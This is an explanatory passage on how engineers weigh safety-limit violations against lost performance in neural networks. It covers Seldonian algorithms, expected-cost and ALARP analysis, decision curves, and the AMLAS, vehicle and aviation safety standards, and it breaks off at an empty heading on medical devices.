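Even a correct multiplier is accurate only for small changes in the limit. At a limit of 5, the multiplier of 0.8 mm per violation predicts that allowing five more violations would improve performance by 4 mm, but the table shows an improvement of only 2 mm. Tightening the limit from 5 to 4 would worsen performance by 1 mm, more than the predicted 0.8 mm. For a convex curve, the multiplier always overestimates the benefit of a large relaxation and underestimates the performance lost from a large tightening.

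The performance given up to avoid a violation is also measured in units of the main loss. Whether a 0.2 mm gain in accuracy justifies one more violation depends on how much accuracy the arm's task needs and how a violation affects people nearby.

### When the algorithm returns no solution

Thomas and colleagues take a stricter approach. Their *Seldonian algorithms*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, may return a network only if they have enough evidence that it meets the limit. The engineer chooses the violation measure, the limit and an acceptable probability of error, such as 5%. The algorithm then:

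1. splits the data into two parts;
2. uses the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test;
3. uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's violation measure;
4. returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

If someone repeated the whole process with many new datasets, no more than about 5% of the runs would return a network that breaks the limit.

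The researchers tested a Seldonian algorithm on a calculator that sets the insulin dose a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death, so new settings must not make low blood sugar more common than the current ones do. In 200 simulated trials, a standard algorithm that only penalised low blood sugar often chose settings that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could find safe improvements with one to five months of data.

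If the algorithm finds no solution in the insulin example, the patient can keep the current settings. That works when the existing system is acceptable, but keeping an old pedestrian detector is also risky if it is already dangerous. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not suit applications where the system has to choose something new.

The engineer should then find out why the candidate failed. *AI Safety*, from UMass, gives two possible reasons: the request may be impossible, or there may be too little data for the confidence required. Thomas and colleagues' job applicants are an example of an impossible request. The two groups of applicants have average aptitudes of 1 and −1. If the average predictions for the groups are equal, their average errors must differ by 2, so no algorithm can make the groups' average predictions close while also making their average errors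 close.

Lack of data is the more likely reason if the candidate's measured violation rate is well below the limit but the upper bound is above it. The statistical method may also be too cautious. One of Thomas and colleagues' algorithms uses Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any measure with a known range. For a violation rate measured on n cases, its 95% bound is

measured rate + √(ln 20 / (2n))

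After 10,000 cases without a violation, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the violation rate, while the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives 0.03%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 1.5 million cases without a violation using Hoeffding's inequality, and about 3,000 using the exact method. An engineer could therefore get a solution just by using a tighter bound.

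A less cautious bound can also be wrong. Thomas and colleagues' more practical algorithms use Student's t-test, which estimates uncertainty from the variation in the data. If testing finds no violations, the data have no variation, and the formula gives an upper bound of exactly zero. The t-test may work well for average prediction errors, but it is unsuitable for rare violations.

If every candidate's measured violation rate is above the limit, more data probably won't help. The team can try another training method, add a run-time filter, restrict where the system operates, or decide not to deploy it. It can also ask whoever set the limit to reconsider it, giving the lowest violation rate achieved and the reasons for accepting that rate. Thomas and colleagues reject the option of ignoring the limit and using an ordinary algorithm.

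Rerunning the algorithm until something passes would also defeat its purpose, unless the team uses a stricter threshold to account for the repeated attempts, as in *Learn then Test*.

### Which requirements suit which approach

A fixed limit makes most sense when it comes from outside the training process. The earlier limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 came from an analysis of what could happen to an aircraft, so it shouldn't change because it is hard to train a network to meet it. The same is true of limits set by law or by the strength of a material. The case for a fixed limit is also stronger if the harm is severe or irreversible, or if it falls on people who gain nothing from better performance.

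Weighing the safety limit afterwards makes more sense when the limit is a rough guess, the violation measure is only loosely related to harm, and mistakes are minor and easy to correct. For example, a delivery robot that carries only parcels might have a limit on how sharply it may turn. If a slightly sharper turn saves a lot of time and damages nothing, there is little reason to insist on the original limit.

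When a requirement is clearly essential but nobody knows whether a network can meet it, the team can set a provisional limit, train a few networks, and look at their violation rates and multipliers. If the team changes the limit, it should record the old value, the new one and the reason, and then test the final network on data it did not use to make that decision.

A team can also combine the two approaches. For insulin, Thomas and colleagues suggest a firm limit on low blood sugar. Within that limit, the algorithm can weigh better control of blood sugar against the smaller long-term harm of injecting more insulin. A badly chosen weight might lead to a worse treatment, but the safety test would still reject, with high probability, any treatment that made low blood sugar more common.

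## How can violations and lost performance be put on one scale?

A penalty weight or a relaxation cost sets an exchange rate between violations and the main loss, but the engineer still has to justify that rate by what violations and worse performance do to people and property.

### Safety gained for reward lost

A tempting shortcut is to divide the improvement in safety by the loss of performance. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, used such a ratio to compare networks for simulated robots. Their own method, SafeQIL, is a form of Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. They compared each network with one trained on reward alone:

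ratio = percentage fall in violation total / percentage fall in reward

In one task, a simulated car has to push an object around obstacles:

| Network | Reward | Violation total | Fall in violation total | Fall in reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1.50 | 245 | – | – | – |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.76 | 88 | 64.1% | 49.3% | 1.30 |
| ICRL | 1.15 | 179 | 27.1% | 23.3% | 1.16 |
| SafeQIL | −0.62 | 57 | 76.7% | 141.3% | 0.54 |
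| VICRL | −9.05 | 56 | 77.3% | 703.3% | 0.11 |

ICRL's ratio is more than twice SafeQIL's, although its violation total is three times as high. This is because ICRL gave up little reward, and dividing by a small loss gives a large ratio. If the application could tolerate a violation total of at most 60, the team would have to reject both networks with the best ratios. Papadopoulos and Vouros prefer SafeQIL to SAC-GAIL for this task when strict safety matters more than efficiency.

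The ratio is also misleading when performance improves. The person who demonstrated the task earned a reward of 7.46 with no violations, but the formula gives them a ratio of −0.25, worse than that of every network in the table.

Percentages also depend on where the reward scale has its zero. If the task gave every run 10 extra points, the car would behave as before, but ICRL's fall in reward would shrink from 23.3% to 3.0% and its ratio would rise from 1.16 to 8.9. All the ratios for the task would grow by the same factor, so their order would stay the same. But a ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the safety gain outweighs the loss, and ratios from different tasks aren't comparable.

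The percentage rise in error also depends on whether errors are squared, and this can change which network ranks higher. Suppose a robot arm has an average error of 10 mm and 100 violations. One retrained network has an error of 11 mm and 83 violations, and another has 15 mm and 10 violations. Dividing the percentage drop in violations by the percentage rise in error gives 1.7 for the first and 1.8 for the second, so the second looks better. If the team squares the errors before comparing them, the ratios become 0.81 and 0.72, and the first looks better.

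### Expected cost

Expected-cost analysis extends the expected-harm total described earlier to cover the consequences of worse performance as well as violations. The engineer adds up the costs over every situation and every output the network might give:

expected cost = sum of P(situation) × P(output in that situation) × cost of that output in that situation

Harm can include lost money, delay and injury, as long as the engineer can express them all in one unit. A network's output causes harm only if someone acts on it, so the analysis has to begin with the decisions that depend on it.

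Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, worked through an example in which a network examines X-ray images of welds. A weld may be sound, cracked, porous (containing gas bubbles), or lacking penetration, which means that the metal didn't fill the full depth of the joint. They tested the network on 246 images:

| Network's answer | Sound welds | Cracked welds | Porous welds | Welds lacking penetration |
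|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 72 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Cracking | 1 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Porosity | 4 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Lack of penetration | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 |

This kind of table is called a *confusion matrix*. The researchers estimated the error rates with a Bayesian calculation rather than taking them directly from the table. The calculation starts by treating every pattern of errors as equally likely and then updates on the test results. On average, this has the same effect as adding one imaginary image to each cell. The network missed none of the 60 welds that lacked penetration, but its estimated chance of calling the next one sound is 1 in 64.

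These are the costs they assumed:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| An inspector examines one image | £350 |
| Repair of porosity | £500 |
| Repair of cracking | £1,000 |
| Repair of lack of penetration | £3,000 |
| Failure from unrepaired lack of penetration | £97,500 on average |
| Failure from unrepaired cracking | Half as much |
| Failure from unrepaired porosity | A tenth as much |

The average failure cost includes both minor failures, such as leaks, which cost about £50,000 each, and major failures, such as ruptures, which cost £240,000 on average. About a quarter of failures are major.

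Di Francesco and colleagues compared three inspection methods. In manual inspection, a person examines every image and never makes a mistake. In automated inspection, the repair crew acts on the network's output. In hybrid inspection, an inspector checks only the images that the network classifies as showing cracking or lack of penetration.

For a sound weld, automated inspection costs money only through needless repairs. After the imaginary images are added, there are 81 sound welds, of which the network calls 2 cracked, 5 porous and 1 lacking penetration. The expected cost is therefore

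(2 × £1,000 + 5 × £500 + 1 × £3,000) / 81 = £93

The other costs follow in the same way:

| True state | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds and manual inspection is cheapest for every kind of damage, so the choice for a whole project depends on what share of its welds are sound. If the three kinds of damage are equally common, the hybrid becomes cheaper than manual inspection when about 84.5% of the welds are sound. This threshold is 82.4% if all the damage is porosity and 87.2% if it is all cracking.

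For a project with 1,000 welds and equally common kinds of damage, the totals are:

| Sound welds | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | £650,000 | £746,000 | £738,000 |
| 900 | £500,000 | £419,000 | £391,000 |
| 950 | £425,000 | £256,000 | £217,000 |

### What drives the weld result

Some of these results depend more on assumptions than on the test. For a weld with lack of penetration, about £1,500 of the £4,502 cost of automated inspection comes from the possibility that the network misses the defect, which it didn't do once in 60 tries. If the network never missed one, automated inspection would cost about £3,000 and would beat manual inspection. By the same arithmetic, the network would need to classify about 270 of these welds without error before automated inspection became cheaper for them.

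Di Francesco and colleagues value such testing by comparing the cost of choosing now with the average cost of choosing once the true error rates are known. For 100 images of welds that lack penetration, knowing these rates exactly would save up to £5,107, so a test that costs more isn't worth buying. For sound welds, further testing is worth nothing, because no likely result would change the choice. Testing money is therefore better spent where the result could change the decision, which may not be where the error rate is most uncertain.

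Two other assumptions favour manual inspection. The first is that inspectors catch every defect. Real inspectors miss some, but the researchers deliberately assumed a perfect one to set the hardest test for the network. The second is that every unrepaired defect leads to a failure. If only half did, the switch to the hybrid would come at about 71% sound welds instead of 84.5%.

### ALARP and gross disproportion

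With 900 sound welds in 1,000, the hybrid saves £109,000 but leaves about seven damaged welds unrepaired. That trade is worthwhile if the goal is to minimise expected cost, which counts a pound of harm the same as a pound of inspection. British safety law gives harm more weight, requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or *ALARP*.

The test comes from coal mining. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every underground road secure, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a legal charity's summary of the leading case. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that doing better wasn't reasonably practicable. In 1949 the Court of Appeal explained that the owner must compare the risk with the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk in place only if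 that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, interprets this as a bias towards safety, so a measure can cost more than it is worth and still be compulsory. HSE has no formula for how much more, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors. For risks to workers, costs may be up to three times the benefits before they count as grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

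In the weld project with 900 sound welds, moving from the hybrid to manual inspection would add roughly £290,000 in inspection and repairs and avoid roughly £180,000 in expected failures. Expected cost therefore favours the hybrid. But the sacrifice is only about 1.6 times the benefit, so with a factor of 3, manual inspection would be required. It would stay compulsory until about 94% or 95% of the welds were sound. This assumes that the whole failure cost represents harm to people. HSE subtracts savings on damaged pipes from the sacrifice, so the factor doesn't multiply them.

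Di Francesco and colleagues describe a network's risk as ALARP once the cost of further verification exceeds its benefit. That amounts to a disproportion factor of 1, which is more lenient than the courts' test unless the risk is very small.

Under ALARP, HSE also expects a team to choose the option with the lowest residual risk among those whose costs aren't grossly disproportionate. It won't accept a much cheaper option that protects people less, even if the company can't afford the better one.

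A network's lost performance can count in this comparison as a sacrifice or as a new risk. HSE counts lost productivity as part of the sacrifice, for example when a new guard makes a machine less efficient. The same would apply to a robot that delivers parcels more slowly because it keeps further from people. But if a car's safer network brakes needlessly and other drivers run into it, the lost performance is itself a danger. When a safety measure creates a new risk from the same hazard, HSE subtracts that risk from the measure's benefit. If the new risk comes from a different hazard, the company must control it separately, and shouldn't introduce the measure if the new risk would still be greater than the old one. Counting those crashes as lost productivity would understate them, because the disproportion factor gives a pound of sacrifice less weight than a pound of harm.

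### The British tolerability limits

Some risks are too high to accept whatever the benefits. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) developed a framework that puts such risks in the top of three regions. Risks in the middle region are tolerable if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and regulators don't normally press for further reductions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the framework from nuclear power to other industries.

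The limits refer to one person's risk of death per year. The upper limit is usually 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These guidelines cover the whole activity, so a team can't use them directly as a network's violation rate. The team has to work out how often a violation would kill someone and how often each person would be exposed.

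The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by a taskforce that the British government appointed, criticized this framework. It found that companies and regulators pay more attention to "as low as" than to "reasonably practicable". For example, one reactor designer added expensive air filters that cut emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The review also found the case law inconsistent. In a Supreme Court case, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law, and lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding. The taskforce recommended a test of plain proportionality, which would bring ALARP closer to expected cost.

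The government has since said it will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

### Decision curves

Decision-curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in medicine in 2006, sets an exchange rate between harms without valuing each one separately. A doctor chooses a *threshold probability*, p, which is how likely cancer must be before they would order a biopsy, and doesn't have to say how bad a missed cancer would be.

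At the threshold, the doctor is undecided, so the expected harm of leaving the patient alone equals that of a needless biopsy:

p × harm of a missed cancer = (1 − p) × harm of a needless biopsy

A doctor with a threshold of 10% therefore treats one missed cancer as nine times as bad as one needless biopsy. At 5%, the figure is 19. The analysis uses this rate to subtract false alarms from the cancers found:

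net benefit = cancers found − false alarms × p / (1 − p)

Researchers usually divide the result by the number of patients. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. Network A finds 90 of them and raises 200 false alarms, while Network B finds 80 and raises 80 false alarms.

| Threshold probability | Needless biopsies equal to one missed cancer | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Biopsy for everyone |
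|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 79.5 | 75.8 | 52.6 |
| 7.7% | 12 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 25.0 |
| 10% | 9 | 67.8 | 71.1 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 40.0 | 60.0 | −125.0 |

B misses ten more cancers and avoids 120 false alarms, so it is the better choice if one missed cancer is less bad than 12 needless biopsies. Doctors who agree that their threshold is at least 10% can choose B without agreeing on an exact figure. A decision curve plots the net benefit over the range of reasonable thresholds. If the network gives each patient a probability instead of a yes or no, the researchers recount its alarms at each threshold.

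The same question works for a network that breaks a safety specification, if someone with experience of the job can say how likely a collision must be before a robot should stop. But the simple version gives every missed cancer the same weight. If one network misses mostly slow-growing tumours and another misses aggressive ones, the team needs to weigh the two kinds separately.

### Three candidates and a break-even price

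Suppose a hospital uses these methods to choose among three candidate networks for a delivery robot. A violation occurs when the robot passes within half a metre of a person at full speed. The hospital will tolerate at most 5 violations per 10,000 trips and wants 95% confidence that the chosen network meets this limit. It tests each network on 100,000 simulated trips.

| Network | Violations found | Rate per 10,000 trips | 95% upper bound per 10,000 | Late deliveries per 10,000 |
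|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 140 |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 290 |

A's measured rate is within the limit, but its upper bound isn't, so A fails for now. To choose between the other two, let r be the number of late deliveries that are together as bad as one violation. The total harm per 10,000 trips, counted in late deliveries, is

late deliveries + r × violations

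| r | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 145 | 160 | 295 |
| 50 | 325 | 240 | 315 |
| 100 | 550 | 340 | 340 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 540 | 390 |

C has 150 more late deliveries than B and 1.5 fewer violations, so the two tie at r = 100. The hospital should prefer B if r is lower than that and C if it is higher. Without the limit, A would be best if r were below 16.

The hospital may have no opinion about r itself. Suppose a late delivery wastes £5 of staff time and one violation in 100 injures someone. At r = 100, a violation is as bad as £500 of wasted time, so an injury is as bad as £50,000. The hospital then only has to decide whether avoiding an injury is worth more or less than £50,000. This *break-even analysis* is often easier than choosing an exact value, because many people who disagree about the exact value will agree on whether it is above or below £50,000.

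The violation rates are uncertain, so the break-even value of an injury is too. The 95% interval for the difference between B and C runs from about 0.5 to 2.5 violations per 10,000 trips, which puts the break-even value between about £30,000 and £144,000. A hospital that values an injury at £200,000 should choose C wherever the true break-even value falls in that range. One that values it at £80,000 has a reason to test further. It should also check the assumption that one violation in 100 causes an injury. If the true figure is one in 50, the break-even value halves to £25,000.

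More testing might also bring A's upper bound below the limit. Even then, A would be the best choice only if the hospital valued preventing an injury at less than £8,000, so a hospital sure that its figure is higher doesn't need to pay for more testing.

Under ALARP, the hospital would compare the cost of C's extra delays, £750 per 10,000 trips, with the value of the injuries C prevents. With a disproportion factor of 3, it could reject C only if it valued an injury below about £16,700, compared with £50,000 under expected cost. A hospital that valued an injury at £30,000 would therefore choose B by expected cost and C under ALARP.

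### Objections to a single scale

The rarest outcomes may make up most of the expected cost. In the weld study, major failures are a quarter of all failures but account for more than 60% of the average failure cost. HSE notes that unlikely, severe events are generally the most uncertain, so the largest part of that cost may have the least evidence behind it.

Adding expected safety harms to lost performance doesn't work if a possible harm is infinite. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases for the most capable AI systems. They write that if there is even a negligible chance that a system will cause human extinction, its severity seems infinite. Every option with any such chance then has infinite expected harm, so the analysis can't rank them. To avoid this problem, they suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which lets a developer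 stop reducing a risk when the sacrifice required would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of making it slightly less likely, and no finite sacrifice can be disproportionate to that. ALARP helps only if someone also gives the harm a finite value or sets a separate limit on its probability.

For smaller disasters, the team can work out how likely a disaster would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the hospital values preventing a death at £2 million. C costs £750 more than B in delays and avoids 1.5 violations, so C is worth the extra cost if more than one violation in 4,000 is fatal, even if nobody else is hurt. By the rule of three, the team would have to observe about 12,000 violations without a death to rule out a fatality rate that high. It can't observe that many in testing, but it can consider the robot's weight and speed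 and the patients' frailty.

Expected cost also ignores who is harmed. The hospital gains from faster deliveries, while the robot may hit a visitor who gains nothing. Suppose the robot makes 50,000 trips a year with network B, with about 10 expected violations and 0.1 expected injuries. If 500 people share the risk equally, each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of injury per year. If half the violations involve one night cleaner, that person's chance is 1 in 20, even though the expected total is still 0.1 injuries.

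HSE deals with this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard. The hospital could do the same and set a limit on each person's risk before comparing totals. It might then keep B but send the robot along another corridor at night. The hospital would still need to consult the cleaner, because a limit doesn't give them a share of the benefit or a say in the decision.

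One accident that kills ten people has the same expected cost as ten that kill one each, but HSE says that society is more averse to the single large accident and that decisions should reflect this. A team can give large accidents extra weight, as long as it states the weight.

A break-even analysis partly answers the most common objection, that nobody can put a price on a life, because it only requires judging whether the value is above or below a threshold. Refusing to name a price still implies one. By excluding A, the hospital's limit costs £200 in delays and prevents 0.025 injuries per 10,000 trips, which is £8,000 per injury prevented.

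Even people who accept a price have to choose how much to discount future costs and benefits. The British Treasury recommends 3.5% a year, so £100 in ten years counts as about £71 now. HSE discounts health and safety benefits by only 1.5% a year, because it assumes that people value safety more as they grow richer. At that rate, a death prevented in ten years counts for 86% of one prevented today. The difference between these rates could by itself change the decision about a safety measure that costs a lot now and protects people for decades. HSE therefore expects companies to vary their assumptions, especially when they use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against a safety measure. It doesn't accept such an analysis as the only argument that a risk is ALARP.

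## What do safety standards and regulators ask of the decision?

Most of the main safety standards for road vehicles, aircraft and medical devices require a team to derive a safety limit from the hazards first, and let it weigh other qualities only among networks that meet the limit. US law on medical devices is the main exception, because it requires the regulator to weigh benefit against risk directly. The standards do not specify how much performance a team should give up for a given reduction in violations.

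The documents also differ in legal force. A manufacturer that doesn't comply with a regulation can't legally sell the product. Standards and guidance are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator makes them compulsory. However, a company that ignored them may struggle to defend its decision after an accident.

### AMLAS, from hazard to requirement

The most detailed public method for making the decision is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), guidance from the University of York that is not legally binding. A team that follows it builds a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the six stages of AMLAS using the example of a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving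 car.

In the first stage, before anyone trains a network, the team decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for example by comparing the car with a careful and competent human driver. It then uses the number of signs on the route, the camera's frame rate and the way the car confirms a detection to work out what the network must do in each image, much as Pai did for the aircraft alert. In the example, the network must find a stop sign within 80 m in 95% of images, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1%, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

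AMLAS doesn't cover the hazard analysis that produces these limits. The team states in the safety case that it assumes the analysis was correct, so it can follow all six stages and still work from an incorrect limit.

In the second stage, the team turns the limits into measures that developers can test. The example uses *mean average precision*, a score that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how accurately it locates them. The score must be at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare and for damaged or partly hidden signs. But it averages over many confidence thresholds, while the car will use only one, so a network could score 0.90 and still miss more than 5% of signs. The team must therefore show that meeting its chosen score guarantees all three original limits.

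The third stage covers the data. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions, such as rain and glare, with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Some are impossible, but the team needs images of all the others. It takes at least 59 images without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, so doing this for every combination would take about 102,000. In the example, the team has too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. It also sets aside verification data that the developers never see.

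### Trade-offs, verification and failure

In the fourth stage, the team trades safety against performance. The team trains many networks and logs the reason for each choice of architecture, training method and settings. A penalty weight is one of those settings, so an engineer who lowered it would have to write down why. Developers may choose a design because it is cheaper or easier to reuse, as long as they show that the network can still meet its safety requirements.

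The team then tests the candidates, rejects any that fail a safety requirement, and picks one of the rest from the Pareto front of misses and false alarms. In the log, the team must justify its choice by how each kind of error would affect the car. A network that missed 1% of signs and raised false alarms in 1.3% of images would be rejected, even if the engineers preferred it to one that missed 4.5% and raised false alarms in 0.9%. A team that finds this result absurd has reason to question the limits, but it would have to do so openly.

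Independent verification comes fifth and is meant to catch networks that developers have unintentionally tuned to their own test data. The verifiers look for realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk, so the violation rate they measure will usually be higher than in ordinary driving. They can also use formal verification. In an illustrative graph, the detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5 on the verification tool's scale. The team can rely on this result only if the car won't drive in thicker fog.

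When a network fails a requirement, the team goes back to an earlier stage. It may collect more data and retrain, but Paterson and colleagues also allow it to change the robustness requirements. Changing them is reasonable if the first version left out a condition or was stricter than necessary for the hazard. A team could also abuse this option by relaxing a requirement just because the network failed. AMLAS makes this harder by requiring evidence that the new requirement still satisfies the safety limits for the whole system, but someone has to judge that evidence.

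The last stage covers deployment. The car's computer may need a compressed version of the network, which can perform worse, so the team repeats the verification tests on the actual hardware. Once the car is in use, monitors check whether the network still meets its requirements, and the car switches to another component or mode if it doesn't. The team also watches for changes that make the requirements out of date. Staff at a hospital using a system for diagnosing prostate cancer found that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers hadn't foreseen this hazard, so the team reopened its hazard analysis.

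### A requirement that changed from 97.3% to 88.9%

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped develop AMLAS, say in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* that AMLAS gives little help with deriving the numbers. They worked through the numbers for a car that uses a network to find lane markings and stay centred on a highway.

In one study, the probability that the car leaves its safe area had to be below 1 in 100 million per hour. From this, the researchers derived that the network's estimate of the car's position in the lane must not be wrong by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 images in a row. Because errors tend to persist, they assumed that the chance of an error grows by a factor of 1.05 from one image to the next. The highest acceptable starting error rate was then 2.7%, or an accuracy of 97.3%.

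They nevertheless set the requirement at 88.9%, which allows four times as many errors. They say they balanced the calculated figure against the car's other safeguards and the results of offline tests. They leave the full derivation to later work, so a reviewer can't yet check whether the change is justified.

The 97.3% accuracy figure is shaky. It matches a calculation that multiplies 143 probabilities, each 5% larger than the one before. The "probability" starts at 2.7% and passes 100% after 75 images. Capping it at 100% would raise the acceptable error rate to about 24%, which means an accuracy of about 76%. The published assumptions don't firmly support either accuracy figure, but because the researchers published them, others can find the problem.

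### Road vehicles

In Europe, a self-driving car needs official approval before it can be sold. UN Regulation 157 covers cars whose driver must be ready to take over, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers those that need no driver within their permitted conditions. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that neither regulation defines "risk" or "safety". Both do define an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk that is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

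That clause sets a minimum, so it doesn't require the manufacturer to choose the safer of two networks that are both safer overall than such a driver. It doesn't require the network to handle every hazard better than a human either, although the regulations also contain specific technical requirements. Nolte and colleagues think some flexibility is necessary, because an overly cautious car provides less mobility, and a law that allowed no risk at all could keep self-driving cars off the road.

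Britain and China are adopting similar tests. The British government's draft safety principles require a car to drive as safely as "a careful and competent human driver". They describe behaviour instead of setting numerical targets, and Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. China released a mandatory national standard in August 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027, uses an attentive and skilled driver as its benchmark, and requires outside organisations to check compliance, according to Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*. In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

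Engineers usually turn to voluntary standards for the details. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases where nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera network that misreads a shadow. The standard requires the company to set acceptance criteria for the residual risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the justifications that the standard accepts, including reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), being at least as safe as a comparable existing system, and preventing more harm than the system causes.

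The standard's example is an emergency braking system that may brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The company can require that the system brake needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose people in one country drive 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 such collisions, or one every 2 million km. By the rule of three, the company would need about 6 million km of test driving without needless braking to show with 95% confidence that the system meets this requirement. For a harm that happens once in 200 million km, it would need 600 million km. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that this approach isn't feasible for highly automated cars, and none of the shortcuts they reviewed can fully replace road testing.

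In this model of the standard, the company repeats the calculation for each kind of hazardous behaviour. A retrained network that misses fewer pedestrians but brakes needlessly more often would have to meet the criterion for each behaviour, and an improvement on one couldn't make up for a failure on the other. If it fails, the company can improve the system, restrict where it operates or hand control to the driver. The final assessment produces a recommendation on release, not an official approval. After release, the company must monitor the vehicles and check whether its estimate of the residual risk was right.

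*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO 21448 for being vague about how to turn a limit for the whole car into one for a component. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) says that acceptance criteria depend on what the people affected expect, so a company has to find out what they expect before it can show that it has met the criteria.

A companion document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, deals with machine learning specifically. It describes properties that a company can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk. ISO lists both documents as due for revision, so their requirements may change. Certification under ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has judged a neural network's errors acceptable. The first certified product, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys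 Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026), is a chip design that protects data travelling between a car's components.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, is based on a safety case, in which the company must support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning, as the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains. The third edition, from 2023, added self-driving trucks. UL 4600 lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable but requires it to track measures of safety in use, and a bad result can invalidate part of the safety case.

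A planned international standard may provide firmer numbers. According to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), Chinese and American experts are leading work on measurable limits for AI in cars. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gave the example of at most one failure per 10,000 hours of operation. Engineers would then divide this allowance among the AI components. At an average of 50 km/h, the limit equals one failure per 500,000 km. That would be strict for minor errors but far too lax for fatal crashes, so the standard will have to define what counts as a failure.

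### Aircraft

Aviation authorities limit how often a failure may happen according to its severity. A minor failure may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours, as in Pai's example, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. Better performance doesn't justify exceeding the limit. If a component exceeds it, the manufacturer has to improve the component or change the aircraft around it, for instance by adding an independent backup.

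It is harder to show that a neural network meets such a limit. Under the guidance in EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the manufacturer documents the network's requirements, data, training and verification, and shows how each follows from the one before. The guidance covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI as a first step towards formal rules, but these are not binding until the agency adopts them.

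The industry's counterpart is ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard from a joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE. An authority can accept a finished industry standard as one way to show compliance with the law, but the authority still decides whether the evidence is good enough to approve an aircraft.

Retraining the network changes the design of the aircraft, so the manufacturer needs approval again. The manufacturer must also report failures that could make the aircraft unsafe, and the authority can order every operator to correct them.

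### Medical devices

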